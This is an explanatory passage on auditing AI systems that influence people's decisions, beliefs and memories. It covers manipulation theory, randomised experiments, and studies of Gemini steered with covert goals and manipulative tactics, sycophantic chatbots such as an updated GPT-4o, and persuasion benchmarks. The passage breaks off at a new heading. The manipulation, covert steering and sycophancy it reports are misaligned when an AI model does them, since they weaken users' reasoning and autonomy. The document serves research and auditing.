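# Auditing and transparency of AI systems that shape human decisions and memory

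## What does it mean for an AI system to shape a decision, a belief or a memory?

An audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a systematic examination of it against a stated question or standard, by someone who can report findings that its maker dislikes. Many audits concern accuracy, security or unfair treatment of particular groups. Others concern whether a chatbot, a news feed or a memory aid changes what its users choose, think or remember. Transparency covers what companies disclose about such systems and to whom. Both subjects draw on philosophy, psychology and computer science, which sometimes use the same words differently.

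Suppose a city council asks residents whether it should close a street to through traffic. A resident with no firm opinion writes her reply using a writing assistant that suggests sentences as she types, most of them in favour of closure. She accepts some, rewords others and sends the letter. A week later she tells a neighbour that she supports closure and always has. Researchers have reproduced the writing part of this case in controlled experiments.

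The assistant may have changed the letter she sent (her decision), the opinion she now holds (her belief) and her memory of what she thought before she sat down to write (her recall), which in this case is wrong. One of these can easily change without another. For example, a hurried writer can send a letter she disagrees with, and another writer can adopt the assistant's view but send nothing. Each therefore needs its own measure. For the decision, a researcher compares her letter with those of similar residents who wrote without suggestions. For the belief, the researcher needs her private ratings from before and after the session, and the same ratings from the comparison group. Her recall can only be checked against a dated record of her earlier opinion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separates belief from decision in this way, with one set of measures for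 changes in belief or preference and another for what the model gets participants to do.

Faulty recall also makes changes in belief harder to measure. A resident who wrongly thinks she always supported closure will honestly say that the assistant did not change her mind. Asking people afterwards whether a system influenced them can therefore miss the people it influenced most.

These systems influence people in different ways. Social media feeds and other recommenders choose what a person sees and in what order. Advisers, from diagnostic tools to shopping chatbots, recommend an option. Writing assistants supply the words. Chatbots with stored memory, meaning what a system keeps about a user between conversations, can continue a theme from one month to the next. Recording and recall aids, such as wearable recorders that summarise the day's conversations, produce an account that a person later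 uses to check her own recollection. Some brain implants read neural activity and deliver electrical stimulation in response, so they can influence a person without her reading or hearing anything.

### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Influence is any change that a system causes in a person's decision, belief or recall, whether good, bad or neutral. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of software that chooses the order of maths exercises. The software is useful only if it changes what pupils believe about maths.

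Rational persuasion is influence through relevant facts and reasons that the person can examine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds the condition that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. If the assistant had given the resident accident figures for her street, with their source, and she had changed her mind after reading them, that would have been rational persuasion.

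Manipulation is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes the usual methods as hiding the influencer's intentions or exploiting emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities so that the person does not scrutinise what is happening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) observes that if manipulation had to bypass reason completely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure would not count. However, the philosopher Michael Klenk points out in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024) that people often believe a credible source without conscious deliberation, and that this is seldom manipulation. Trusting a source that has earned it does not damage anyone's ability to reason, but trust that a system has produced by other means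 might.

Coercion, by contrast, leaves a person's ability to reason intact but removes the alternatives. Carroll and colleagues adopt a definition in which the coercer leaves the target only one acceptable choice, which the target then rationally takes. A search engine that people depend on could come close to this by hiding results. Deception, on the usual account, involves intending to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false. Carroll and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation, because a manipulator can also use the truth. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can tell him about real recent crashes. Similarly, the writing assistant could mention a real accident on the resident's street but omit that it happened twenty years ago.

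Nudges are the hardest influences to classify. A nudge is a subtle, non-coercive influence that someone deliberately introduces to help people make better choices. A surgeon who says that an operation has a 90% survival rate, rather than a 10% fatality rate, may be nudging the patient towards it. Defenders reply that the surgeon has to frame the rate one way or the other. A writing assistant likewise has to put some sentence first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot avoid bumping into each other, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. Similarly, the fact that some slant is unavoidable does not justify choosing a particular slant for its effect. But the analogy does not establish which nudges are manipulative, and philosophers have reached no consensus on which psychological mechanisms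 make them so.

### Four axes for describing a case

Carroll and colleagues set out four axes on which the competing definitions differ: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An auditor can describe a system on each axis before anyone agrees on a verdict.

A system has an incentive for some behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward, or reduces its loss, during training. Auditors can look for incentives with a causal influence diagram, which has nodes for the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the quantity that training maximises. The system has an incentive to change the user when a path runs from its action, through the user's state of mind, to the reward. Suppose the developer of the writing assistant trains it to maximise the number of suggestions that a writer accepts over a whole session. Such a path then exists, because an early sentence can shift the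 resident's opinion, and a resident with the shifted opinion accepts more of the later sentences. If training rewards only the acceptance of the current sentence, the path through later acceptances disappears. A system with an incentive may never act on it. An assistant can also reproduce a slant from its training text, so the auditor has to examine the data as well as the objective.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This does not imply that the system is conscious. One definition they review has four conditions: the system had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The first condition is easy to establish for the writing assistant. Establishing the third requires knowing how the model represents the writer, which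 a language model does not display.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is attempting to change her. The resident saw every sentence before she accepted it, but she did not notice that most favored the same side. Asking her whether she noticed is a poor test of covertness, because people misunderstand how systems work and the question itself can prompt a yes.

Judging harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The resident's opinion before the session is a poor baseline, because people also change their minds without an assistant, often for the better. Carroll and colleagues discuss attempts to estimate this "natural" change and find that they involve value judgements. The resident could be compared with someone who wrote alone, someone who used a rival product, or someone whose assistant offered balanced sentences. These comparisons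 can give different answers, and none establishes whether closing the street is good for her.

The axes also reveal a disagreement about whether manipulation must be covert. Carroll and colleagues think it probably must, because a person who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats covertness as common in manipulation, but neither necessary nor sufficient. Klenk gives two examples of manipulation that isn't hidden. An estate agent bakes cookies before a viewing, and buyers know why the house smells of them. A company makes a subscription tiresome to cancel, and keeps customers who understand what it is doing. Klenk's position is more convincing. If manipulation had to be hidden, a company could put a notice on the screen and its system would no longer count as manipulative, leaving users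 to resist the influence themselves.

### Whether manipulation requires intent

Several definitions of manipulation require intent. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists three components, which are an intention to change a decision, an incentive to change it, and deniability as the manipulator perceives it. On the "trickery" account, the manipulator intends to make the target violate some norm of belief, desire or emotion, like a scammer posing as a relative in trouble. One good reason to require intent is that it excludes accidents. A system trying random actions during training may once produce a covert and harmful one that its objective happens to reward. Carroll and colleagues argue that a definition that counts this as manipulation seems too lax, because the behaviour is accidental and forms no pattern.

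One objection to defining manipulation by intent is that a system can trick people without anyone intending it to. Klenk describes website owners who use software that tests several page designs and automatically adopts the most effective. The owner wants sales and gives no thought to how the winning page achieves them. If the page works by trickery, this would not be manipulation under an account that requires an intention to trick, and neither would anything done by an AI system that has no intentions. Klenk instead proposes indifference as the criterion, so that influence is manipulative when it aims at some effect and its means are not explained by the aim of revealing reasons to the person. An aim can be a function here, so a feed that selects posts because they hold attention would qualify even if nobody meant harm. Klenk concedes that generative AI might be manipulative by nature under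 this criterion, in which case the term could not distinguish manipulative generative AI from the rest.

Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation requires intent under United States law but not under United Kingdom law.

An auditor who cannot establish intent can still test how a system behaves. Klenk suggests comparing a system's actual output with what it would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons to this user in this situation. For the writing assistant, the auditor could collect suggestions under normal settings, collect a second set after instructing the assistant to lay out the considerations that bear on the resident's choice, and count the considerations missing from the first set. Klenk offers the comparison as an initial idea and reports no trial of it, and someone would have to decide which considerations bear on the choice. The auditor can also check whether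 the slant recurs across many writers or appears once, and whether the assistant changes tactics when a writer resists, which would look more like planning than accident. Separate measurements can establish how often a system uses manipulative tactics (its propensity) and how much people change as a result (its efficacy). An auditor cannot identify manipulation from the words alone, because the same sentence, such as Klenk's example "you promised to give it to me", can belong to a guilt trip or to a harmless conversation.

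### Configuration and the weight of testimony

The resident's assistant combines a model with a configuration, the settings that shape its behaviour towards a user. These settings are the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, usually hidden from the user), the persona, the stored memory and, in a feed, the ranking rules. Two people who use the same model with different configurations may in effect be using different systems.

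*Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) offers an account of how chatbots can change what people believe. It starts from recent psychiatric reports of delusions that appear or harden during long conversations with chatbots. Many more users report milder shifts in conviction. The paper treats a chatbot's statements as testimony, meaning information about the world from an apparently social source. In this account, how far a statement changes a person's beliefs depends on its "precision", the weight the person gives it relative to what they already believe. Settings such as the chatbot's persona and memory change that weight.

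The standard Bayesian rule for combining two estimates shows the mechanism. If a person holds opinion *b* with weight *p*, and hears testimony *t* to which she gives weight *q*, then:

new opinion = (*p* × *b* + *q* × *t*) / (*p* + *q*)

As an invented example, suppose the resident's support is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a weight of 3, and the assistant's sentences express a view of 90. If she gives the assistant a weight of 1, she moves to 60, and if she gives it a weight of 3, she moves to 70. The weight of her own opinion also grows, from 3 to *p* + *q*, so she becomes more certain as well as more favourable. This is reasonable if the assistant has given her new evidence, but a mistake if it has only repeated her own words, as a chatbot that mirrors its user does.

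Morrin and colleagues list design choices that might increase the weight users give to a chatbot's testimony. A warm, agreeable persona may make the testimony seem more reliable. Stored memory lets the chatbot bring back earlier themes, which gives a story continuity and can make it feel truer. Personalisation selects arguments that suit the user's outlook. The list also includes training objectives and the randomness of the output. The worry is that users will give the testimony more weight when it is no more accurate. Open disagreement and stated uncertainty should have the opposite effect. Morrin and colleagues cite an experiment in which longer answers raised users' confidence without being more accurate, and another in which short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters and agrees, left people with more extreme political attitudes and more certainty about them.

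Those experiments are consistent with the account but don't establish it. The paper is a theoretical proposal with no dataset of its own, and the clinical reports cannot test it, because heavy use of a chatbot may be a symptom of a developing delusion rather than its cause. But the paper makes predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. It predicts that, on average, more memory and certain personas will make conviction grow faster and reduce the user's attention to contrary sources, while more disagreement will make people readier to revise a belief after a contradiction. A fair test would assign people at random to different settings of one model and track their beliefs over weeks. If the beliefs of those given the warm persona and long memory changed no more than the others' did, that would be evidence against the account. Morrin and colleagues point to a randomised trial that has already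 used this method, in which researchers varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its users, in graded doses. That trial studied attachment and beliefs about AI, so the account's central prediction still needs a separate trial.

### Three audiences for transparency

Transparency about such a system can serve the public, an auditor or the user, but information that is useful to one may be useless to another. For the public, Morrin and colleagues propose that companies publish short descriptions of significant changes to these settings, with the reason for each change and the plan for monitoring its effects. Outsiders would then know when a company had, for example, made its chatbot warmer by default, but not what effect the change had. An auditor has to find that out and needs enough access to do so, which can range from sending prompts and reading replies to studying internal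 records or running experiments on planned changes.

The user's need is more immediate. *Why we turn to AI systems*, a think-tank policy paper from the Centre for Future Generations, argues that influence is compatible with self-determination only if the person can in principle be aware of it, evaluate it against her own goals and contest it. The resident therefore needs to learn, while she can still change the letter, that the suggestions lean one way. Morrin and colleagues suggest controls that limit memory between conversations, modes that favour disagreement over affirmation, and a health warning when users choose certain personas. Their paper does not test any of these proposals.

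Even with complete access to a model, an auditor lacks much of the information needed to judge its effect on people. The resident's opinion after the session depends on how firmly she held the earlier one, on whether she has friends who will argue with her, and perhaps on how well she slept, none of which is recorded in the model. The auditor would also need to compare her with a resident who wrote alone, and to track the slow drift over months that the Centre for Future Generations expects to cause harm well before any clinical diagnosis. In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that a routine update to GPT-4o, one of its chatbot models, had inadvertently made it much more sycophantic. An auditor with the old and new versions could have confirmed the change in an afternoon by sending both the same prompts, but could not have learned from those tests how it affected the people who were talking to the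 model at the time. According to Morrin and colleagues, OpenAI has released no data on those effects.

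## How can an auditor measure an AI system's influence on people?

The most reliable way to measure a system's influence on people is a randomised experiment. For the writing assistant it would run as follows:

1. Several hundred residents privately rate their support for closing the street, from 0 to 100.
2. A computer assigns each resident at random to write a letter either with the assistant or with a control, such as a plain text editor.
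3. Everyone rates their support again.
4. The auditor compares how far the two groups moved.

The estimate is a subtraction:

effect = (average change with the system) − (average change in the control group)

If average support rose from 50 to 58 among residents who used the assistant, and from 50 to 53 among those who wrote alone, the assistant's effect is 8 − 3 = 5 points. The subtraction removes anything that moved both groups, such as spending ten minutes thinking about traffic. Random assignment makes the comparison fair because it spreads different kinds of residents evenly across the groups, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. If residents chose for themselves, those who used the assistant might be busier or less sure of their views than those who didn't. The same design can measure effects on decisions and recall.

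Comparing a slanted assistant with a plain editor measures the effect of the whole assistant, so an auditor who wants to isolate the effect of the slant needs a balanced assistant as the control. The auditor also has to choose the outcome measure carefully, and before seeing the data. For example, an assistant that agreed with everybody might push supporters up by ten points and opponents down by ten, and the average change would be zero. Measuring how far each person moved away from the midpoint would reveal the effect.

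### How many people an experiment needs

The smaller the effect, the more people the auditor has to recruit. For two groups of equal size, the standard approximation is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (shift to detect)²

The 1.96 comes from a 5% two-sided test, which would wrongly report an effect, in either direction, in 5% of studies of a system that had none. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real. Suppose that individual changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points. Detecting a 3-point shift then takes about 697 people per group, and detecting a 1-point shift takes nine times as many, about 6,270. Even 697 per group gives only a rough estimate, because the 95% confidence interval extends about 2 points either side. A study that measured 3 points could not rule out a true effect of 1 or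 of 5. An auditor could conclude very little from a study with fifty people per group that found no effect.

No user would notice a 1-point shift in her own opinion. But suppose, again as an illustration, that opinions on a question form a bell curve around the midpoint, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Shifting everyone by 1 point in the same direction would move about 2% of them across the midpoint, or 20 million out of a billion users. The real figure would be much lower, since a billion people will not all discuss one question with a chatbot. Still, a single model in a single configuration can bias every conversation in the same direction, whereas the biases of people's friends and newspapers partly cancel out.

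### Google DeepMind's study of Gemini 3 Pro

In March 2026, Google DeepMind reported using this design in a large study of its own model, Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes nine experiments, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India), with 10,101 crowd workers in total. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, rated the belief again and then faced choices that appeared to have real consequences.

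About a third of the participants in each domain were in the control group and read six flip cards. The others talked with Gemini for at least five turns. Under "explicit steering", the system prompt contained a covert goal, such as winning the participant's support for a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. Under "non-explicit steering", the prompt contained a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate, and it prohibited inventing misinformation or deceiving. Because the flip cards were also one-sided, the experiment measures how much more a slanted conversation influences people than slanted reading does. A chatbot that did no better than the cards may still have changed many minds.

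In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus ($3 in the United States) to a non-profit the researchers invented. In the finance experiments, they divided a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and could ask to see an adviser and stake a small extra bonus on their split. In the health experiments, they chose between two fictitious supplements, and could ask for advice or give up part of the bonus for a trial supply.

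The researchers counted two kinds of belief change. A belief "flipped" if the participant initially opposed the side that the chatbot or cards promoted and then crossed the midpoint of the scale. It was "strengthened" if the participant started neutral or on the promoted side and moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

The study reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In finance, 35% of eligible participants flipped after reading the cards (odds of 0.54) and 65% flipped after talking with the explicitly steered model (odds of 1.87), for an odds ratio of 3.44. A ratio of 1 would mean that participants flipped at the same rate with the chatbot as with the cards.

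| Domain and outcome | Explicit steering, odds ratio (95% interval) | Non-explicit steering, odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) |
| Policy: belief flipped | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) |
| Policy: signed petition | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) |
| Policy: donated | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) |
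| Finance: belief flipped | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) |
| Finance: staked bonus | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
| Health: belief strengthened | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
| Health: belief flipped | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
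| Health: paid for a trial | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

Conversation changed participants' beliefs more than what they did with their money. On policy, 31% of eligible participants switched positions after the cards, compared with 46% and 49% after the two kinds of conversation. Donations rose only from 12% to about 15%, and the intervals just include no difference. Finance was an exception, as the share of participants who staked their bonus rose from 52% to 60% under non-explicit steering and 62% under explicit steering.

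Much of the gap between the odds ratios for finance (4.76) and health (1.04) comes from the controls. The cards strengthened beliefs in 17% of eligible participants in finance and 58% in health, where the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group. After talking with the explicitly steered model, 49% of participants in finance and 59% in health had strengthened their beliefs, so the finance chatbot had the higher ratio but strengthened beliefs in a smaller share of people. An auditor who reads only the ratios could conclude that health advice is safe from influence, when a few short reviews strengthened beliefs in nearly as large a share of participants as the health chatbot did. The paper also suggests that safety training on medical topics may have made the health chatbot less engaging, as participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable.

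Participants in India also differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health experiments, they strengthened their beliefs less often but committed to an action or a payment more often. An audit that measured only beliefs, or recruited only in Britain, would have missed this.

### Why counting manipulative tactics is not enough

The study also measured propensity, though only in the policy experiments. A second language model checked each of Gemini's replies for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false urgency, and "othering and maligning" (blaming or disparaging an out-group). At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

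The instruction to manipulate more than tripled the use of manipulative tactics. The share of participants who flipped was 49% with the instruction and 46% without it, a difference well within the range of chance. The researchers found no significant difference between the two kinds of steering on any other policy outcome. They conclude that how often a system uses manipulative tactics does not consistently predict how effectively it influences people.

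On policy, the evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that a large increase in visible tactics came with at most a modest increase in influence. Each of the groups eligible to flip on policy had a little over 500 people, so a gap between them would have to be about 9 percentage points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Explicit steering also had the higher odds ratio in eleven of the twelve rows above and tied in the twelfth. The rows share participants, so they are not twelve separate tests, but the pattern suggests that explicit steering adds some influence. It also made a clear difference to strengthened beliefs in finance and to flipped beliefs in health, where nobody measured the tactics.

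One possible reason is that some tactics backfire. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in the model's favour, while maligning an out-group or casting doubt on the participant's sources of information was associated with more. These correlations cannot establish cause, because the model chose its tactics during the conversation and may have turned to guilt when a participant was already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for multiple comparisons. Another possible reason is that the list of eight tactics leaves out much of what persuades people. The model argued for one side under both kinds of steering, and selecting only true facts that favour one side doesn't necessarily involve any of the listed tactics.

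An audit that only counts bad behaviour can therefore underestimate or overestimate a system's influence. A company could remove every appeal to guilt from its chatbot without reducing the chatbot's influence on users, and might even increase it. Another chatbot might fail the audit for frequent, clumsy attempts to pressure users, even though it changed hardly anyone's mind. Those attempts would still be a fault, because trying to weaken someone's reasoning wrongs them even when it fails.

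The count is also uncertain. The judging model agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples. On a harder set, built from replies that an earlier version of the model had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time.

### Simulated users, design checklists and conversation logs

Experiments with thousands of participants are slow and expensive. Auditors have three cheaper methods, but each lacks something that such an experiment provides.

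A benchmark can replace human participants with a second language model. For *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a model to help write most of 1,000 scenarios in which a simulated user with a given personality and weakness asks an assistant for help. A hidden instruction sets the assistant's objective. The researchers ran four-turn conversations with 13 assistants and had a judging model score each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulation tactics. Four assistants (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2) averaged above 30 out of a possible 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower although it ranks among the more capable models, so capability alone does not determine the score. Flattery was among the most frequent tactics, and outright denial of facts never occurred in the 13,000 conversations.

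CogManip measures a "resistance index" instead of efficacy. The index runs from 0 if the simulated user gives in completely to 1 if it keeps its independence. Higher tactic scores were associated with lower resistance, with a correlation of −0.89. However, GPT-4o both played the user and served as the judge, so the correlation may show only that the model has a consistent idea of what manipulation looks like and how a victim ought to respond. Emotional blackmail had the strongest link to lost resistance in CogManip, whereas appeals to guilt were associated with less change among the real people in Google DeepMind's study. The two categories do not match exactly, but the disagreement is about how people respond to manipulation, which a simulated user is supposed to predict.

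Using simulated participants instead of real people can change even how often tactics appear in an AI system's replies. When Google DeepMind repeated its policy conversations with simulated participants, the share of replies containing a tactic rose from 30.3% to 64.5% under explicit steering and from 8.8% to 22.3% under non-explicit steering.

Better simulated users might narrow the gap. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *COGNITIVE WORLD MODEL for Progressive BDI/E Trajectory Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, trained a model on about 150,000 turns of conversation to track a user's beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions. It matched the labelled emotion in 78% of turns, compared with 36% for GPT-5.5 without such training. Its similarity score for beliefs was also higher, at 0.77 against 0.47. For intentions, which are closest to decisions, the scores were almost equal at 0.46 and 0.44.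 The comparison favoured the trained model because its training labels came from the same annotation procedure as the test labels. For now, simulated users are useful for quickly comparing two versions of a chatbot and for trying instructions too dangerous to test on people.

A second method is to inspect the system's design. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a study for the Center for Democracy and Technology, identifies 37 dark patterns from existing catalogues that could apply to chatbots. Dark patterns are deceptive or manipulative design choices that may undermine a user's autonomy or well-being. Some occur in conversation, such as prolonging a chat after the user has tried to leave or simulating vulnerability. Others, such as default data sharing and obstacles to deleting an account, occur outside it, so a benchmark built on transcripts would miss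 them. The study presents its examples as illustrations and the effects on users as hypothetical, so an auditor cannot use the list to determine how many users encounter a pattern or how it affects them. The list is most useful as a source of patterns to test, for instance by randomly assigning users to a version with or without the pattern.

The third method is to study real conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning the potential for a conversation to distort the user's picture of reality, replace her value judgements, or take over decisions that ought to express her values. Severe potential for distorting reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In most of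 these, the chatbot endorsed what the user already believed, including elaborate theories of persecution, rather than inventing falsehoods. Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

Logs come from real users with real problems, an advantage no recruited sample can match, but they contain no control group and usually no record of what the user believed beforehand. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measure the potential for harm. They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user returning to say that a message drafted by the chatbot "wasn't me", and found signs of distorted action in 0.018% of conversations and of distorted beliefs in 0.048%. They think these figures are probably a lower bound, because most people who regret a decision do not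 go back and tell the chatbot. An auditor reading the logs would find no sign of harm to the resident with the slanted letter, who accepted some suggestions and left content.

Classification errors could instead make the figures too high. When the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, a classifier that wrongly flags even 1 harmless conversation in 1,000 will produce more false alarms than real cases. Sharma and colleagues checked their classifier against human ratings and found that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would meet that standard for every conversation except those that humans rated severe.

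Among the logged conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more approval than average, which matters to any company that relies on customer satisfaction. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but without a control group the researchers could not tell whether the model or the users had changed.

### Separating facts, personalisation and training

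Comparing a system with a control gives the system's total effect. To find out which part of the system produces that effect, an auditor has to vary the parts independently. For example, she could prepare eight versions of a chatbot by combining three choices: an ordinary model or one further trained to persuade, access to the user's personal details or none, and an instruction to argue from facts or no such instruction. She then randomly assigns each participant to one version. The effect of personalisation is the average difference in influence between versions that differ only in access to personal details. She can use the same participants to measure the effects of all three choices.

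In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues examined what makes chatbots politically persuasive. The amount of factual information in the replies mattered most. Personalisation had only small effects, so a chatbot could be highly persuasive while knowing nothing about the person it was talking to. Other research has found that messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile are considerably more persuasive. The results may differ because the researchers meant different things by personalisation, so an auditor should test the form the product uses, whether stored memory, a psychological profile or the user's name.

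Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) examined the role of information more closely in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The control group chatted with a model about a neutral, non-political topic. In the first two experiments, people who discussed a British policy with a persuasive AI system moved about 14 points further towards the AI's side than the control group did. Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000, moved people by 8.3 points.

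The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. Because of this obvious difference, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a version of the AI that had to write short replies at human speed. This version had no lead over the debaters, who had by then received coaching. The number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of how much they learned and how strong the arguments were fell roughly twice as far as their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation or felt understood.

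This is good evidence that volume and speed matter, but weaker evidence that facts do, because the restriction changed the length, delay and number of claims at once. The case that facts matter rests on a comparison across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, in which the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. A direct test would vary only the number of claims, holding length and speed constant.

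The accuracy of the claims made little difference to how persuasive they were. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much was false. Persuasion through factual claims is therefore not necessarily harmless. Rational persuasion requires facts that the person can examine, and few people can examine 37 claims in 15 minutes. An audit should check whether the claims are true as well as measure how much people changed their views.

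The last of the four experiments measured a decision. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, those who had talked with the AI gave 21 pence more on average, and those who had talked with professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. Donations let an auditor measure influence in real money, though people give away a bonus they received minutes earlier more easily than their wages.

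### Slow change, paid participants and serious harm

Critics can fairly object that a 15-minute experiment is a poor model of a chatbot that someone uses every day for a year. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, and in the people who replied, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision to donate. Measuring attitudes only on the day therefore greatly overstates the lasting effect of a single conversation. But some effect remained, and nobody in the study had a new conversation on the topic every week. A year of use could matter more than any one session if small effects add up, or less if people grow wary or bored. Only an experiment that assigns people to different versions for months, and measures them repeatedly, can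 show which happens. The follow-up does weaken the suspicion that participants merely gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since an effect produced by politeness should not last for months.

Unlike ordinary users, paid participants have agreed to take part in a study, read attentively because they are paid to, and usually have no stake in the topic. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders held in 45 of 49 subgroups, which makes it unlikely that one unusual kind of participant produced it. But this result is not evidence about people who would never sign up. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that 14 minutes of sustained attention is hard to obtain outside a paid study, so persuasion by an unwanted political chatbot would probably be weaker. Paid studies may well underestimate the influence of a companion app whose users talk to it for hours by choice.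 A company can avoid the problem by randomly assigning its own users to two versions of a product, but outside auditors can rarely do this without the company's help.

The ethical objection to experiments on influence is the hardest to answer. No review board would let researchers try to talk people out of their savings or their medication. Participants in Google DeepMind's research risked a few dollars on invented funds and supplements, then watched a video explaining the deception and took a quiz to confirm they understood it. Yet the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An experiment can show that a system changes choices about small sums, but auditors have to infer whether it would also change choices about large ones.

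Average effects also hide harm that falls on a few people. Sharma and colleagues saw signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about 1 conversation in 300. If recruits resembled those users, a group of 697 would include two or three such people, and a careful researcher would screen them out. Even if they stayed in the study, a chatbot could do them great harm while barely changing the group's average. Conversation logs suit such cases better, because an auditor can search millions of them for the few that went badly and check whether a change to the product makes them rarer. However, logs lack a control group, and the auditor needs the company's permission to read them.

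## How do AI systems change what people remember, and how can a memory aid be tested?

An auditor can measure an AI system's effect on recall with the same randomised design she would use to measure its effect on opinion. Unlike an opinion about closing a street, a memory of an event is usually either right or wrong, so she also needs a reliable record of the event. She then counts the true and false details that each group reports.

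People remember an event by rebuilding it from partial traces and filling the gaps with expectations and things they have learned since. They also have to judge where each detail came from, which psychologists call source monitoring. Someone who mistakes a detail from a later conversation for something she saw has a false memory, a recollection of something that did not happen or happened differently. She isn't lying, and she usually doesn't notice the error.

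### The misinformation effect

In 1974 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" or "contacted" each other. The average estimate was about 41 miles an hour with "smashed into" and 32 with "contacted". In another experiment, they asked students a week after the film whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the 50 students who had heard "smashed" said yes, compared with 7 of the 50 who had heard "hit".

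*Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding* (Karanian, Thomas and Race, 2024) describes the three-step procedure that later research mostly follows. People witness an event, often on video. They then read or hear an account of it that contains some false details, and later they take a memory test. The misinformation effect is the damage this account does to their memory of the event. Researchers usually measure it by how many more false details these people report than a control group does.

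Suggestion can also produce memories of whole events that never happened. In Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell's "lost in the mall" experiment, 25% of participants reported a false childhood memory of getting lost in a shopping centre. A larger recent replication found 35%. Repeated questioning strengthens the effect. In one experiment that *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’* reviews, students recalled none of the invented childhood events at the first interview, 17.6% at the second and 25.4% at the third. The rates depend heavily on the method and on what researchers count as a memory. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a systematic review, found that the share of people reporting any recollection of an invented event, however vague, ranged from 12% to 93%.

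Sceptics have long argued that some of these people have not misremembered anything. A witness may say yes to a false detail because she trusts the account more than her own memory. *Self-delivered misinformation* suggests separating such cases from changed memories by warning people before the test that they may have received false information. Those who were merely deferring to the account can then report what they remember, while those whose memories have changed should still report the false detail.

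### A chatbot that misleads witnesses

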